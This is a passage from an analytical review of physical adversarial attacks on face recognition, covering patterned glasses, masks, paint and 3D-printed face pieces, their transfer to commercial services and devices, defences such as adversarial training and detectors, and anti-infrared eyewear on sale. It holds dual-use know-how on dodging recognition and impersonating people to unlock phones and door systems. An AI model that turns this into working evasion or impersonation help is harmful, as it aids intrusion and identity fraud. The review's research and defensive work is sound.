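The test conditions may have been unusually favourable to the recognition systems. The paint moved typical similarity scores considerably closer to the threshold, but the scores started very high because the pictures were sharp and taken on the same day in the same light. Several volunteers also reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint, though these reports are anecdotal, with no count or control. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use stricter thresholds.

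Volunteers who normally wear glasses also posed with their ordinary glasses on, and recognition accuracy was on average 1.9 percentage points higher in those pictures. The article reports only averages across all 20 people and puts differences between demographic groups in a supplement, so it doesn't show whether the paint worked a little on everyone or very well on a few.

### How much the covering does by itself

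Even a mask with nothing printed on it disrupts face recognition. In the corridor, the plain blue mask reduced recognition from 75% to 53% of frames, about a third of the drop caused by the adversarial fabric mask. The masks printed with half a face had no computed pattern, yet they caused about two thirds of the adversarial mask's drop. Random paint accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy lost with the chevrons.

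How much of a mask's effect comes from simply covering the face depends heavily on the reference photographs. In software, Zolfi and colleagues compared masked faces with an average of bare-faced pictures. Plain masks lowered the score from 0.73 to between 0.40 and 0.43, barely above the threshold of 0.38 they used in the corridor. When the reference also included pictures with masks drawn on, faces in plain masks scored about 0.55. A system that stores only bare faces would thus fail to recognise many people in any mask, and an adversarial print would add less. These models were not designed for masked faces, and official tests of ordinary masks are a better guide to how covering alone affects commercial algorithms.

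Covering a small part of the face is less effective. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers hold a phone near the mouth in front of a commercial camera. The camera still recognised them when the screen was black, white or filled with a random pattern. Patches computed with the method of Zolfi and colleagues succeeded in 28% of attempts. Those patches were personalised and shown on a lit phone screen, so this result is weak evidence of how well the universal cloth mask works.

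Size matters most for computed patterns. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a study of systems that find the same person in pictures from different cameras, reports a retrieval score (mean average precision) of 90% without a patch, 75% with a random one and 0.4% with a computed one. Shrinking the computed patch to a third of its size weakened the attack, raising the score from 0.3% to 60%. The experiment doesn't establish that the patch would work on any wearer.

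A universal pattern especially needs the extra area, because each wearer gets only part of its effect. That part may be enough to bring the score below the threshold on a large surface but not on narrow frames. This would explain why shared masks held up better than shared glasses against ArcFace in the digital tests by Tong and colleagues.

The other advantage is position, because a mask hangs from the ears and fits over the nose, which puts the pattern in nearly the same place on everyone. The designer can simulate that place in advance. A forehead patch sits on a fairly flat, rigid part of the face, though someone has to stick it on at the right height.

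In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues consider masks better for dodging in general but glasses better for universal attacks, because glasses keep their shape and cover the area around the eyes, which recognition models use as a consistent reference point. They cite no trial in which universal glasses beat a universal mask, and the results of Tong and colleagues suggest that universal masks work better.

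The argument about the eyes has some support, however. When Kaznacheev and colleagues trimmed their patch from the top, it lost little of its effect, but when they removed the strip just above the eyebrows, the effect almost disappeared. A narrow band in the middle of that lower edge kept most of the effect. Large frames reach about as high as the eyebrows, so universal glasses might work better than their small area suggests. Testing this would require putting both the glasses and plain frames of the same shape on a few dozen strangers.

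## Tests on unfamiliar models and commercial systems

In most of these trials, the researchers chose the recognition model and computed the pattern for it. A designer who doesn't know the model has to query the system or rely on transfer, in which a pattern computed for one model also works on another.

### Querying and transfer

A program can improve a pattern by querying the system after each change and keeping the changes that help, but this takes many queries. Detailed answers are more useful, because a similarity score can show an improvement too small to change a yes-or-no answer. A universal pattern takes more queries than a personalised one because the program has to test each change on many faces.

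Querying is practical with an online service, where anyone with an account can upload pictures, but useless against a street camera whose results the wearer never sees.

With transfer, the designer never contacts the target system. If the pattern fails, she doesn't find out why, or even that it has failed.

Black-box systems differ in how they prepare the picture before the model receives it, as well as in the model itself. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) criticises earlier studies of transfer for comparing only recognition models. The operator's threshold is usually unknown too.

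### Four impersonations on Face++

Face++ is a commercial cloud service that, in 2016, let customers train a recogniser on their own photographs. Sharif and colleagues trained one on the same photographs as their ten-person classifier. For each picture they then uploaded, the service returned the three most likely people, with a confidence score for each.

Glasses in random colours immediately worked for dodging on several pictures, so the researchers considered dodging too easy to be worth studying and tested impersonation with four pairs of people. They drew two pairs at random and chose two difficult ones, in which the target was not among the three names the system returned for the wearer's bare face. A search program adjusted the glasses using the returned names and scores. The researchers ran it three times for each pair, and all twelve runs succeeded.

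| Person in the picture | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A colleague | Sharif | 25 |
| The same colleague | Clive Owen | 59 |

Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month at the time, so a limit of that size would not have stopped the attack.

The test was also easy in other ways. The gallery held ten people and the attack didn't have to exceed a threshold, so the glasses only had to make the target's name come first out of ten. The program began each run with 25 randomly coloured pairs, so an average of 25 queries suggests that one of these had already succeeded before the search began. Each pattern was made for a single picture, and the researchers never printed any.

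### Transfer between VGG and OpenFace

In 2019, Sharif and colleagues tested whether dodging glasses computed for their VGG classifiers also fooled their OpenFace classifiers, and vice versa. They hadn't designed the glasses to transfer. The last column of the table repeats the earlier control's dodging rates for ordinary glasses on the model under test.

| Glasses computed for | Tested on | Personalised, digital | Personalised, worn | Universal, digital | Ordinary glasses, digital |
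|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 44% | not tested | 14% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 52% | 82% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10% | 28% | not tested | 3% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 12% | 20% | 26% | 5% |

The glasses fooled OpenFace much more often than VGG, probably in part because OpenFace made more mistakes with glasses of any kind. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak target model as much as a good pattern. The same may be true of the forehead patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues on FaceNet.

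The results for worn glasses come from the videos of the three researchers and include only frames in which the glasses had already fooled the classifier they were made for. The share of all frames that fooled the second classifier could therefore be lower. This selection may also help explain why transfer to VGG was higher with worn glasses than in software, even though printing and filming would normally weaken a pattern. Frames that fool one classifier may show the face at an angle that is difficult for any classifier. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only three wearers.

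The universal glasses transferred slightly less often than the personalised ones in one direction and about twice as often in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable, although Sharif and colleagues call the success rates similar. The universal glasses came from sets of ten pairs made by training on 100 people, and it is unclear from the article whether the percentages count individual pairs or people for whom at least one pair worked.

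If the figures of 82% for OpenFace and 26% for VGG count people for whom at least one of ten pairs worked, the success rate of each pair could be much lower. Assuming the pairs succeed independently, a single pair would need to fool OpenFace only 16% of the time and VGG only 3% of the time to produce those figures. Ordinary glasses had higher dodging rates than that on both classifiers. However, real successes are not independent, and the universal tests used photographs that the classifiers recognised with particular confidence, so ordinary glasses would probably have done worse on those photographs.

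The experiment shows that universal glasses can transfer, at least as a set and in software, but not that they transfer better than personalised ones. They might, because a pattern that has to work on a hundred faces can't depend on the peculiarities of one photograph. But transfer suffers when a pattern depends on the peculiarities of one model, and a universal pattern can still do that. A fair test would give each person one personalised pair and one shared pair, and try both on the same unfamiliar models.

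### Patterns that look like parts of a face

Later researchers designed patterns specifically to transfer to other models. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) noticed that older methods overfit, producing patterns that relied on quirks of the model they were computed on. When the team allowed stronger colour changes, success against other models first rose and then fell.

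To fix this, they limited the patterns to those that an image generator trained on photographs of faces could produce. The glasses-shaped area then contains realistic pieces of eyes, eyebrows and skin instead of abstract colours. Different recognition models presumably respond to real facial features in similar ways, since they all have to tell faces apart.

A comparison with a generator trained on pictures of cars supports this explanation. Patterns from the car generator succeeded at impersonation in 98.5% of cases against ArcFace, the model they were computed on, but in only 9.5% against CosFace. Patterns from the face generator succeeded in 100% of cases against ArcFace and 58% against CosFace. The car generator was therefore flexible enough to fool a known model, even though its patterns rarely worked on another.

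Xiao and colleagues also tested the glasses digitally on the face-comparison services of Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud company. They used personalised patterns, which they computed without querying the services. The table gives success rates for glasses computed on ArcFace, with 400 pairs of celebrity photographs for each goal.

| Content of the glasses-shaped area | Dodging, Face++ | Dodging, Aliyun | Impersonation, Face++ | Impersonation, Aliyun |
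|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same area of the target's face, pasted in | not tested | not tested | 24% | 9% |
| Pattern from an older transfer method | 16% | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Pattern from the face generator | 80% | 99% | 34% | 17% |

The first row is the kind of control that *SAP-DIFF* lacked. Pasting in part of the target's face fooled Face++ about a quarter of the time, more often than the older computed pattern did. The new patterns succeeded only ten percentage points more often than pasting. With glasses computed on FaceNet instead of ArcFace, impersonation on Face++ succeeded in 12.5% of cases, half as often as with the pasted photograph. On the commercial services, whether the new method beats pasting therefore depends on which public model the designer uses, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as clearly better.

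Dodging again worked much better than impersonation. But the researchers didn't test plain frames, so it isn't clear how much of the 99% on Aliyun came from covering the area around the eyes. The article explains how they set thresholds for the public models but gives no thresholds for the two services, and a different threshold would change every percentage in the table.

The physical test used only one volunteer, who wore printed glasses made for three different targets. For each target, the researchers took 100 frames from a frontal video and tested them only on CosFace and FaceNet. With the new glasses, similarity to the target ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 and was higher than with the older method in five of six comparisons. The researchers report no success rates, so the result doesn't establish that the printed glasses would have fooled any face recognition system.

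### Printed meshes on phones and access-control systems

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran much larger physical tests on commercial products in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. Their attack, AT3D, replaces the flat print with a 3D-printed piece of face that the wearer sticks over her own. A computer adjusts the piece's shape and colours, but only through the settings of a statistical model of human faces, so it still looks like part of a face. The researchers made each piece for one wearer to impersonate one target.

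The first tests compared different shapes in software, on 400 pairs of people. With a piece covering the eyes and nose, one of three commercial recognition services (Amazon, Face++ or Tencent, anonymized in the article) accepted the wearer as the target in 87% of cases. A flat pattern in the same area succeeded in 36%. Pieces covering only the area around the eyes succeeded in 54%, and pieces shaped like a respirator in 50%. At least on this service, covering the eyes and nose therefore worked better for impersonation than covering the mouth and chin.

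For the physical tests, Yang and colleagues printed eye-and-nose pieces for 50 pairs of wearers and targets. The average similarity to the target rose from 22 to 82 on the first service, from 8.5 to 84 on the second and from 24 to 75 on the third. The article doesn't give the services' thresholds or the number of pairs that would have passed them.

The tests on complete devices are more informative, because a device either accepts the wearer or doesn't. The researchers tested two phones and two access-control systems. All four had a depth camera and anti-spoofing checks, and the access-control systems also had an infrared camera.

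| Device | Attempts | Accepted as the target |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 50 | 23 |
| S-2 | 10 | 6 |
| S-3 | 10 | 7 |
| S-4 | 10 | 3 |

On S-1, 33 of the 50 wearers scored above the recognition threshold, and 10 of these then failed the anti-spoofing check. The other three devices had so few attempts that even the difference between 3 and 7 successes could be due to chance.

This is the strongest physical evidence that a personalised pattern can fool a commercial system whose model the designer doesn't know. It goes well beyond the earlier trials, in which impersonation often failed even when the designer had full knowledge of the model. Yang and colleagues compare their work with seven earlier attacks and list only two as tested on commercial recognition systems.

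It is less certain how much the adversarial computation contributed. Each piece's design starts from the target's own features, and the researchers report no test with an ordinary 3D print of the target's eyes and nose. A plain print might also have unlocked some of the devices, given how well a pasted photograph did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. The article also counts pairs instead of people, so there may have been fewer than 50 different wearers.

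The results are weak evidence about glasses, because a resin piece that covers the eyes and nose has far more room for false facial features than a pair of frames. Few people would wear such a piece in the street, either. Borsukiewicz and colleagues similarly write that recent physical attacks in general transfer better than earlier ones, but often require special fabrication and equipment or a separate computation for each identity.

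### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

In the newest test of this kind, in March 2026, Leonenkova and colleagues tried dodging against an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera that had already enrolled the volunteers. They computed personalised patches on three public models together (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace), and each volunteer held a phone near the mouth to display the patch.

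Each of the five volunteers tried five patches per method, five times each, for a total of 125 attempts per method. The new patches prevented correct recognition in 56% of attempts when computed with a smoothness penalty and in 48% when computed without it. Three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of attempts. The camera still detected a face when the new patches worked. Blank screens and random patterns had not prevented recognition, so the computed design evidently caused much of the effect.

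Patches made with the smoothness penalty did better on the camera than those made without it, and they also produced lower similarity scores on Face++ and on MobileFaceNet, a small public model. The penalty exists mainly for printing, and the article presents not needing it as an advantage of showing patches on a screen, but these results don't support leaving it out. However, the difference on the camera was only ten attempts out of 125, and five people are too few to settle the matter.

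The new patches worked on the camera but were not clearly effective against Face++. Their average similarity scores on Face++ were 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the earlier methods. Leonenkova and colleagues give no score for the same people without a patch, so we can't tell whether any of the methods had much effect.

A lit screen avoids a printer's colour errors, and a volunteer can hold it where it works best, so printed patches of the same design might do worse. Even with the screen's advantages, the camera recognised the volunteers in nearly half of the attempts or more.

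### Why commercial results age

The provider of a cloud service can replace its recognition model or change how it prepares pictures at any time without telling customers, so a test result may not hold for later versions. The articles discussed here name services or describe devices, but they don't identify the version of the recognition model, so nobody can later check whether it has changed.

Face++ illustrates the problem. Researchers have attacked it repeatedly over ten years, but the results can't be combined into a trend.

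| Study | What the researchers submitted to Face++ | Amount of testing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | photographs with glasses added by software | 4 pairs of people, 3 runs each | success and number of queries, with a ten-person gallery |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2021 | photographs with glasses-shaped patterns added by software | 400 pairs per goal and photograph collection | success rate at an unstated threshold |
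| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | photographs of people wearing 3D-printed pieces | 50 pairs | average score, with the service's name concealed |
| Leonenkova and colleagues, 2026 | photographs with patches on a phone screen | 5 people | average score |

Each of these patterns was made for one wearer. Retesting the earlier patterns would have been the simplest way to find out whether the service had become harder to fool, but none of the later studies did so. The 34% impersonation rate from 2021 also can't be compared with the twelve successes from 2016, because the 2021 test involved comparing two faces and the 2016 test involved choosing among ten names.

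Some of this secrecy is justified. Yang and colleagues did not name the makers of the phones and access-control systems they tested, and Leonenkova and colleagues reported their findings to the camera's manufacturer without naming it publicly. But nobody else can repeat a test without knowing which device the researchers used, and a manufacturer that receives such a report may change the product soon afterwards.

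The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues cites only four studies that used complete real-world systems, and the phones it gives as examples (the iPhone 11, Samsung Galaxy S10 and Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro) all date from 2019. An attack's success or failure on one of these phones is poor evidence of how it would perform on a phone sold in 2026. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues still describe getting attacks to transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge. They also find a lack of studies that compare different systems or examine what happens when an operator changes the match threshold.

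None of the tests on Face++, Aliyun, Amazon, Tencent, phones, access-control systems or the unnamed camera used a pattern made for many wearers. The closest thing to such a test is the handful of volunteers in face paint who reported that their phones wouldn't unlock. Researchers can easily test phones and cloud services, but they seldom have access to the watchlist systems of police forces, shops and casinos, where a ready-made dodging pattern would matter most.

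## Human observers and technical defences

A pattern that fools the recognition model can still fail if a guard notices the glasses or the operator has set up defences against them. In 2019 Sharif and colleagues tested both possibilities with a survey of onlookers and an automatic attack detector.

### How real the glasses look

Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, through an online survey service. They said they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns and asked participants to label each pair of glasses as real or generated by an algorithm. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones in random order. The glasses differed only in their colouring.

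| Designs | Labelled real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| All adversarial designs from the 2019 generators | 47% |
| Personalised, for digital dodging | 52% |
| Universal, for digital dodging | 38% |
| Personalised, for digital tests with an attack detector | 43% |
| Personalised, for physical trials | 45% |
| 2016 method, for digital tests | 31% |
| 2016 method, for physical trials | 34% |

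Even the real designs were judged real only 61% of the time, probably because software had copied their colours and textures onto a frame shape they weren't made for. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Universal glasses were judged real 14 percentage points less often than personalised ones with the same goal. They were still judged real slightly more often than the personalised glasses of 2016, so the better method made up for the realism lost by sharing a pattern.

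Individual designs varied widely around these averages. The most convincing 26% of the generators' designs for digital tests passed as real more than 60% of the time, as did the most convincing half of the real designs. Only 14% of the designs for the physical trials did this well. A designer could pick from these, but the most convincing design isn't necessarily the one that works best against the model, and a universal design also has to work for many wearers.

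The researchers treated every label as independent in their significance tests, although each participant gave 30. This makes the results look more certain than they are. A gap of 14 points among 301 people is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Universal patterns look less realistic, probably because the generator has fewer to choose from. Many different patterns may fool a model for one wearer, so the generator can find one that also looks like ordinary glasses. Each additional wearer rules out some of these patterns, and those that remain may all look odd. The training procedure probably makes this worse. It stops as soon as the classifier makes the desired mistake. This presumably takes longer for a pattern that must work on ten faces, so the generator moves further from the realistic designs it started with.

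Sharif and colleagues divided people into groups of similar faces to make the shared designs less conspicuous. They report that the grouped designs did look less conspicuous, but this was their own team's opinion.

The study is limited evidence of how people would react to glasses on a face, because the participants saw flat pictures that were neither photorealistic nor three-dimensional. In the physical trials, the pattern was printed on glossy photo paper and stuck to a 3D-printed frame, and an onlooker might notice the paper before the pattern. On the other hand, unlike a passer-by, the participants were looking for fakes. They also judged whether the glasses were real, but a wearer needs to avoid attention, and a guard may stare at a garish pair without doubting that it came from a shop.

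Participants in the 2019 study took the original Carnegie Mellon frames for real glasses only about a third of the time, even when shown as flat pictures. This doesn't support the claim in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a 2023 survey, that the glasses "appear completely normal to other people".

More recent work treats visibility as a serious limit but rarely measures it. Wei and colleagues argue that suspicion, unwanted attention and legal trouble determine whether anyone can use a worn pattern, however well it fools the camera. *IAP* (2025), which proposes a patch that people can't see, says balancing stealth and effectiveness is an unsolved problem that limits most stealthy patches to dodging. The "human evaluation" in the 2026 face-paint trial by Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested how well models recognised painted people, not what other people thought of the paint.

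### Training on ordinary glasses

The simplest technical defence is to train the model on more pictures of people in glasses. Before their 2019 attacks, Sharif and colleagues added generated but harmless glasses to half of the pictures in each training batch. The extra pictures alone didn't help the OpenFace classifiers, so the researchers also added layers to the network.

The retraining reduced accidental errors but did not stop computed patterns. All the 2019 attacks targeted retrained classifiers, and personalised glasses still let the wearer dodge recognition in every digital attempt. Training on harmless designs helps a model cope with typical glasses, but an attacker searches for the rare pattern that the model handles worst.

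The retraining may have done more against weaker patterns, such as the 2016 glasses that no longer hid Sharif in the 2019 trial.

### A detector with a perfect score

Another approach leaves the recognition model unchanged and adds a second network to detect attacks. Sharif and colleagues built such a detector from an earlier design that had worked well against faint changes to images. It takes as input the internal features of the VGG network after its fourth pooling layer (pooling layers shrink the image data) and estimates whether someone has tampered with the image.

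The researchers trained the detector on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, paired with altered versions that evaded recognition. When they tested it on pictures of 20 other people, it flagged every altered picture and no ordinary ones.

The attack on the detector added it to the objective, so the generator had to produce glasses that fooled the face classifier and that the detector gave a probability above 0.5 of being harmless. Dodging still succeeded every time against both VGG classifiers. Impersonation succeeded every time against the smaller classifier and in 90% of attempts against the larger, compared with 88% without the detector.

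The perfect score therefore applied only to attacks designed without regard to the detector. A designer who took it into account lost only some realism in these digital tests. Survey participants labelled 43% of the adapted glasses real, compared with 49% of the other designs for digital tests. This suggests that a technical defence can help human observers indirectly, by forcing designers to use stranger patterns.

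The researchers did not test universal glasses against the detector or print any of the adapted designs. The result also depends on access to the detector's internals, which someone selling glasses for use under unknown cameras wouldn't have.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answer for each attacked picture. Developers had mostly trained models against faint changes to the whole image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this approach against the 2016 glasses, using a classifier that recognised ten people. Under strong attacks, even the best version correctly identified fewer than 40% of the attacked photographs, and it identified only about two thirds of ordinary ones. Another standard defence, which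 adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, identified fewer than 20% correctly even under fairly weak attacks.

The same models were much more accurate on the faint changes they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the training attack was too unlike glasses. They replaced it with a rectangle covering about 10% of the picture. For each training photograph, the computer slides a grey rectangle over the face to find where it most disrupts recognition, fills the rectangle with a computed pattern, and trains the classifier to identify the person despite it. The rectangle stands in for any worn object, so the developer doesn't need to know which accessory an attacker will choose.

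This made the classifier far more resistant to adversarial glasses. Tong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, later put the improvement at 80%.

Wu and colleagues also tested a patch that resembles a universal pattern. They computed it from 27 photographs of nine people to make the classifier identify all nine as the tenth person. The table shows how often each classifier still identified the nine correctly when software pasted the patch onto their validation photographs at random positions and angles.

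| Defence | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 41% | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| Training on faint changes | 94% | 48% | 34% | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| Random noise | 99% | 62% | 36% | 34% | 25% | 16% |
| Training on wide rectangles | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 81% | 24% |
| Training on square rectangles | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 63% | 44% |

Training on rectangles almost cancelled the effect of patches covering up to 15% of the picture, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. The protection broke down as patches grew to more than twice the size of the training rectangles. Some of that drop may have come from the patches hiding the face, but this was not tested with a blank patch. Oddly, training on faint changes made the classifier more vulnerable to the smallest patch than it was with no defence.

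This is encouraging for defenders, but the patch was tested only on people whose photographs had been used to design it, and the classifier had to distinguish only ten people. The patch and the glasses also differed in size, position and goal, so we can't tell from these two tests whether the defence works better against shared patterns.

### The same defence on other networks

Tong and colleagues retrained their five closed-set classifiers on rectangles and attacked them again with glasses, stickers and masks. The retrained VGGFace classifier identified more than 70% of people correctly despite glasses or stickers, but it remained very vulnerable to masks. Retraining FaceNet cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24%, but protected it much less against glasses and stickers. Masks still worked more than 70% of the time on the other four networks.

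Size may explain part of this. The mask's colour grid measures 160 by 80 pixels, about a quarter of the picture, before the software fits it to the face. The rectangle defence failed against patches of that size in the earlier test. But size can't be the whole explanation, because FaceNet resisted masks better than it resisted the smaller accessories.

All of these tests took place in software, and none of the retrained models compared embeddings. Tong and colleagues found that systems that do are easier to fool with shared patterns, so a defender would most want to know whether retraining helps those systems.

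A separate experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests that replacing the model offers some protection. When the designer knew everything about the classifiers, personalised glasses fooled them 98% to 100% of the time. When she knew the type of network but had to train her own copy on different photographs, the rate fell to between 26% and 90%. When she knew neither the network nor its training photographs, it fell to between 3% and 23%.

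Embedding systems benefited less from secrecy. Attackers with neither piece of information still succeeded with glasses 79% of the time against VGGFace and 54% against FaceNet. Both are old networks, and the newer models in the trial by Borsukiewicz and colleagues recognised over 90% of painted faces without any added defence. Choosing a better model may therefore protect against a worn pattern as well as adding a special defence to an old one, though nobody computed the paint to defeat a specially defended model.

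### Finding a patch and removing it

Other defences try to locate the pattern and keep it from influencing the result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one of the more rigorous designs, PatchGuard++. PatchGuard++ uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only the features near it. It then masks one area of features after another and compares the predictions. If masking an area changes the prediction, a patch there may have caused the original one.

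This logic gives provable guarantees for patches up to a chosen size, but it comes from general image recognition. Faces look harder to protect because hiding the area around the eyes could change a prediction even when there is no patch, and because eyeglass frames stretch across the face instead of sitting in one compact square.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested several older defences on faces, using the FaceNet recognition model and photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The attacks were GDPA and RHDE, two existing methods of making patches. The table gives the percentage of faces recognised correctly.

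| Defence | No patch | GDPA patch | RHDE patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG compression of the whole picture | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| LGS, which smooths areas of sharp colour change | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| FNC, which limits unusually strong internal features | 100% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| SAC, which outlines the patch and removes it | 100% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| Jedi, which looks for areas of irregular detail and fills them in | 100% | 74.2% | 43.9% |

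SAC and Jedi recovered about half of the accuracy lost to one attack and almost none of that lost to the other. Testing a defence against only one kind of patch can therefore make it look much better than it is. Compressing the picture lowered accuracy to 44.1% even without a patch, about as much as the stronger attack did, because it disturbed the fine local features that face recognition relies on. The LGS row is strange because the model apparently recognised faces better with a GDPA patch than without one. The article's own method, DIFFender, uses a diffusion model to find the patch and redraw what lies beneath it, and its examples include physical patches.

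Redrawing the hidden part of the face can remove a misleading pattern, but it can't recover the wearer's real features because the generator has to invent them. This limits its use against dodging, since the system still has to recognise the wearer from whatever remains visible. An impersonation attack usually fails once the false features are removed.

Cohen and Sharif's infrared glasses fit this reasoning, since a model trained to handle partly covered faces resisted impersonation much better than dodging.

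Wei and colleagues suggest that software for removing image noise may neutralise a worn patch by treating it as noise, but they don't cite a test of this. Such software seems more likely to work on speckled patterns than on the smooth areas of colour that designers use because they survive printing.

According to *IAP*, recent defences look for high-saliency regions, the parts of a picture with an unusually large influence on the model's decision. An attacker may try to evade them with a less prominent patch, and *IAP* aims for changes too faint to see. Wearable patterns can't easily do the same, because printing and photographing would wash out such faint colours.

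### Liveness checks, staff and bare faces

Presentation-attack detection checks that the camera is seeing a live, undisguised person. A depth camera can reject a flat photograph, an infrared camera can reveal materials that don't look like skin, and the software may prompt the user to move. Someone in patterned glasses passes the most basic form of this test because she is alive and her face has a normal shape. To reject her, the system would have to treat the glasses as a disguise, which could also inconvenience people who wear ordinary ones.

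The best evidence on anti-spoofing checks comes from a test of 3D-printed face pieces rather than glasses. Yang and colleagues found that the check on one device stopped 10 of the 33 wearers who had passed recognition. Sharif and colleagues' physical trials of glasses included no such check, so their success rates don't apply to a phone or door lock that has one.

These checks also protect against impersonation better than against dodging. A door can stay shut when someone fails a check, but a street camera that flags a suspicious face still hasn't identified the person, so someone has to go and find out who it is. Wu and colleagues argue similarly about attack detectors in general, objecting that even perfect detection doesn't settle what the system should decide.

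Staff, where present, can ask people to take off their glasses. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) dismisses hat stickers and similar objects as impractical because people must remove them in places such as airports, and it proposes make-up instead. The claim about removal is the article's own observation, not an official rule. Removing the glasses defeats personalised and universal patterns equally well, however the pattern is adjusted. But this defence requires a checkpoint where people stop, which most surveillance cameras don't have.

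Staff would be much less reliable at spotting suspicious glasses by eye. Suppose one in 1,000 people with glasses wears a universal pattern, and a guard judges glasses as accurately as the survey participants judged pictures. Among 1,000 such people, the guard would have a 62% chance of spotting the adversarial pair, but would also stop about 390 people in ordinary glasses. Real glasses on real faces might be easier to judge, and a trained guard could do better. Still, Sharif and colleagues are probably right that human supervision mainly rules out conspicuous attacks.

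### Whether a shared pattern is easier to stop

Universal patterns are plausibly easier to defend against. If thousands of people wear the same design of glasses, a defender can buy a pair, photograph them on many faces and train the model to ignore the pattern. A personalised design may exist as a single print, which the defender might never see.

The evidence that widely shared designs are at a special disadvantage is mostly indirect. The survey measured one disadvantage, which was that universal glasses looked less like shop designs. The rectangle defence worked well against a patch made from nine people's photographs, but Wu and colleagues had not collected that patch or trained on it. Their defence needs no examples of the attacker's design, so its success is not evidence that sharing a design widely makes it easier to defend against.

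Tong and colleagues tested shared patterns and retrained models, but report results for shared patterns only on models that were not retrained. Sharif and colleagues tested personalised glasses and sets of ten universal pairs on the same retrained classifiers, and in software both still let most people dodge recognition. However, those classifiers had trained only on harmless glasses, and the two tests used different criteria for success. No study discussed here compares the two kinds of glasses on equal terms on a model trained to resist computed patterns, so the claim remains an inference.

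The operator can update the face recognition model at any time, but the pattern on a pair of glasses can't change once it is printed. An update may stop the glasses from working, and a person who bought a universal pair would probably not know. A universal pattern also stays in use longer than one made for a single occasion, which gives the defender more time to find it.

The designer can respond, however, by generating new designs. Sharif and colleagues point out that the variety of their generators' output helps both sides, because a defender can train on many generated designs and an attacker can choose one unlike any seen before. The detector experiment shows how much a designer with access to the defence can achieve by computing a new pattern. Training on one popular pattern might therefore stop that pattern without making the model much safer against the next one, just as training on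 rectangles protected some networks from glasses but not from masks.

A proper test would start with one universal design and a personalised design for each wearer, all computed for the same model. The defender would receive copies of the universal design, retrain the model and test both kinds on people whose photographs were not used in the design or the retraining. The designer would then compute new patterns of both kinds against the retrained model. If the old universal glasses failed but new ones worked as well as the old ones had before retraining, collecting designs would protect an operator only until the new glasses went on sale.

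## Products on sale and cameras in use

Several companies sell glasses that they say interfere with face recognition, but none of the eyewear makers discussed here claims to have computed a pattern to fool a recognition model. Their glasses either block infrared light or carry a bold design chosen by eye. The computed patterns that went on sale in August 2026 are for clothing, and they target software that detects people rather than face recognition.

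### Lenses that stop infrared light

Face-unlock phones and some security cameras shine infrared light on the face and record the reflection. A lens that absorbs or reflects this light appears black in the image and hides the eyes. The effect doesn't depend on the wearer's face or the recognition model, so the maker can sell everyone the same lens.

Reflectacles says that its lenses appear black on infrared cameras and block the three-dimensional face mapping that Face ID uses to unlock iPhones. BGR's *Steer Clear Of Public Facial Recognition With This Simple Glasses Upgrade* gives 2026 prices of $208 and $228 for two models. Reflectacles also says that its reflective frames confuse ordinary face recognition and hide the face in flash photographs taken in dim light. The flash claim is plausible because a shiny frame can reflect enough light to spoil the picture, but it would do much less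 in daylight without a flash.

The online retailer Zenni Optical makes a more cautious claim for ID Guard, a lens coating with a pink sheen. It says the coating reflects near-infrared light to help disrupt unwanted tracking. Zenni launched ID Guard in July 2025, the month Help Net Security published *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025). Doud (2025) reports that a Zenni director said the company had designed the infrared-blocking coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors.

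Solir Optics adapted its sunglasses from eyewear for cannabis growers, who wanted to block the artificial light in their greenhouses. The glasses cost $70 to $100, and Solir says they can interfere with cameras in casinos, concert venues and supermarkets. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* relays these claims from the New York Post and mentions no test.

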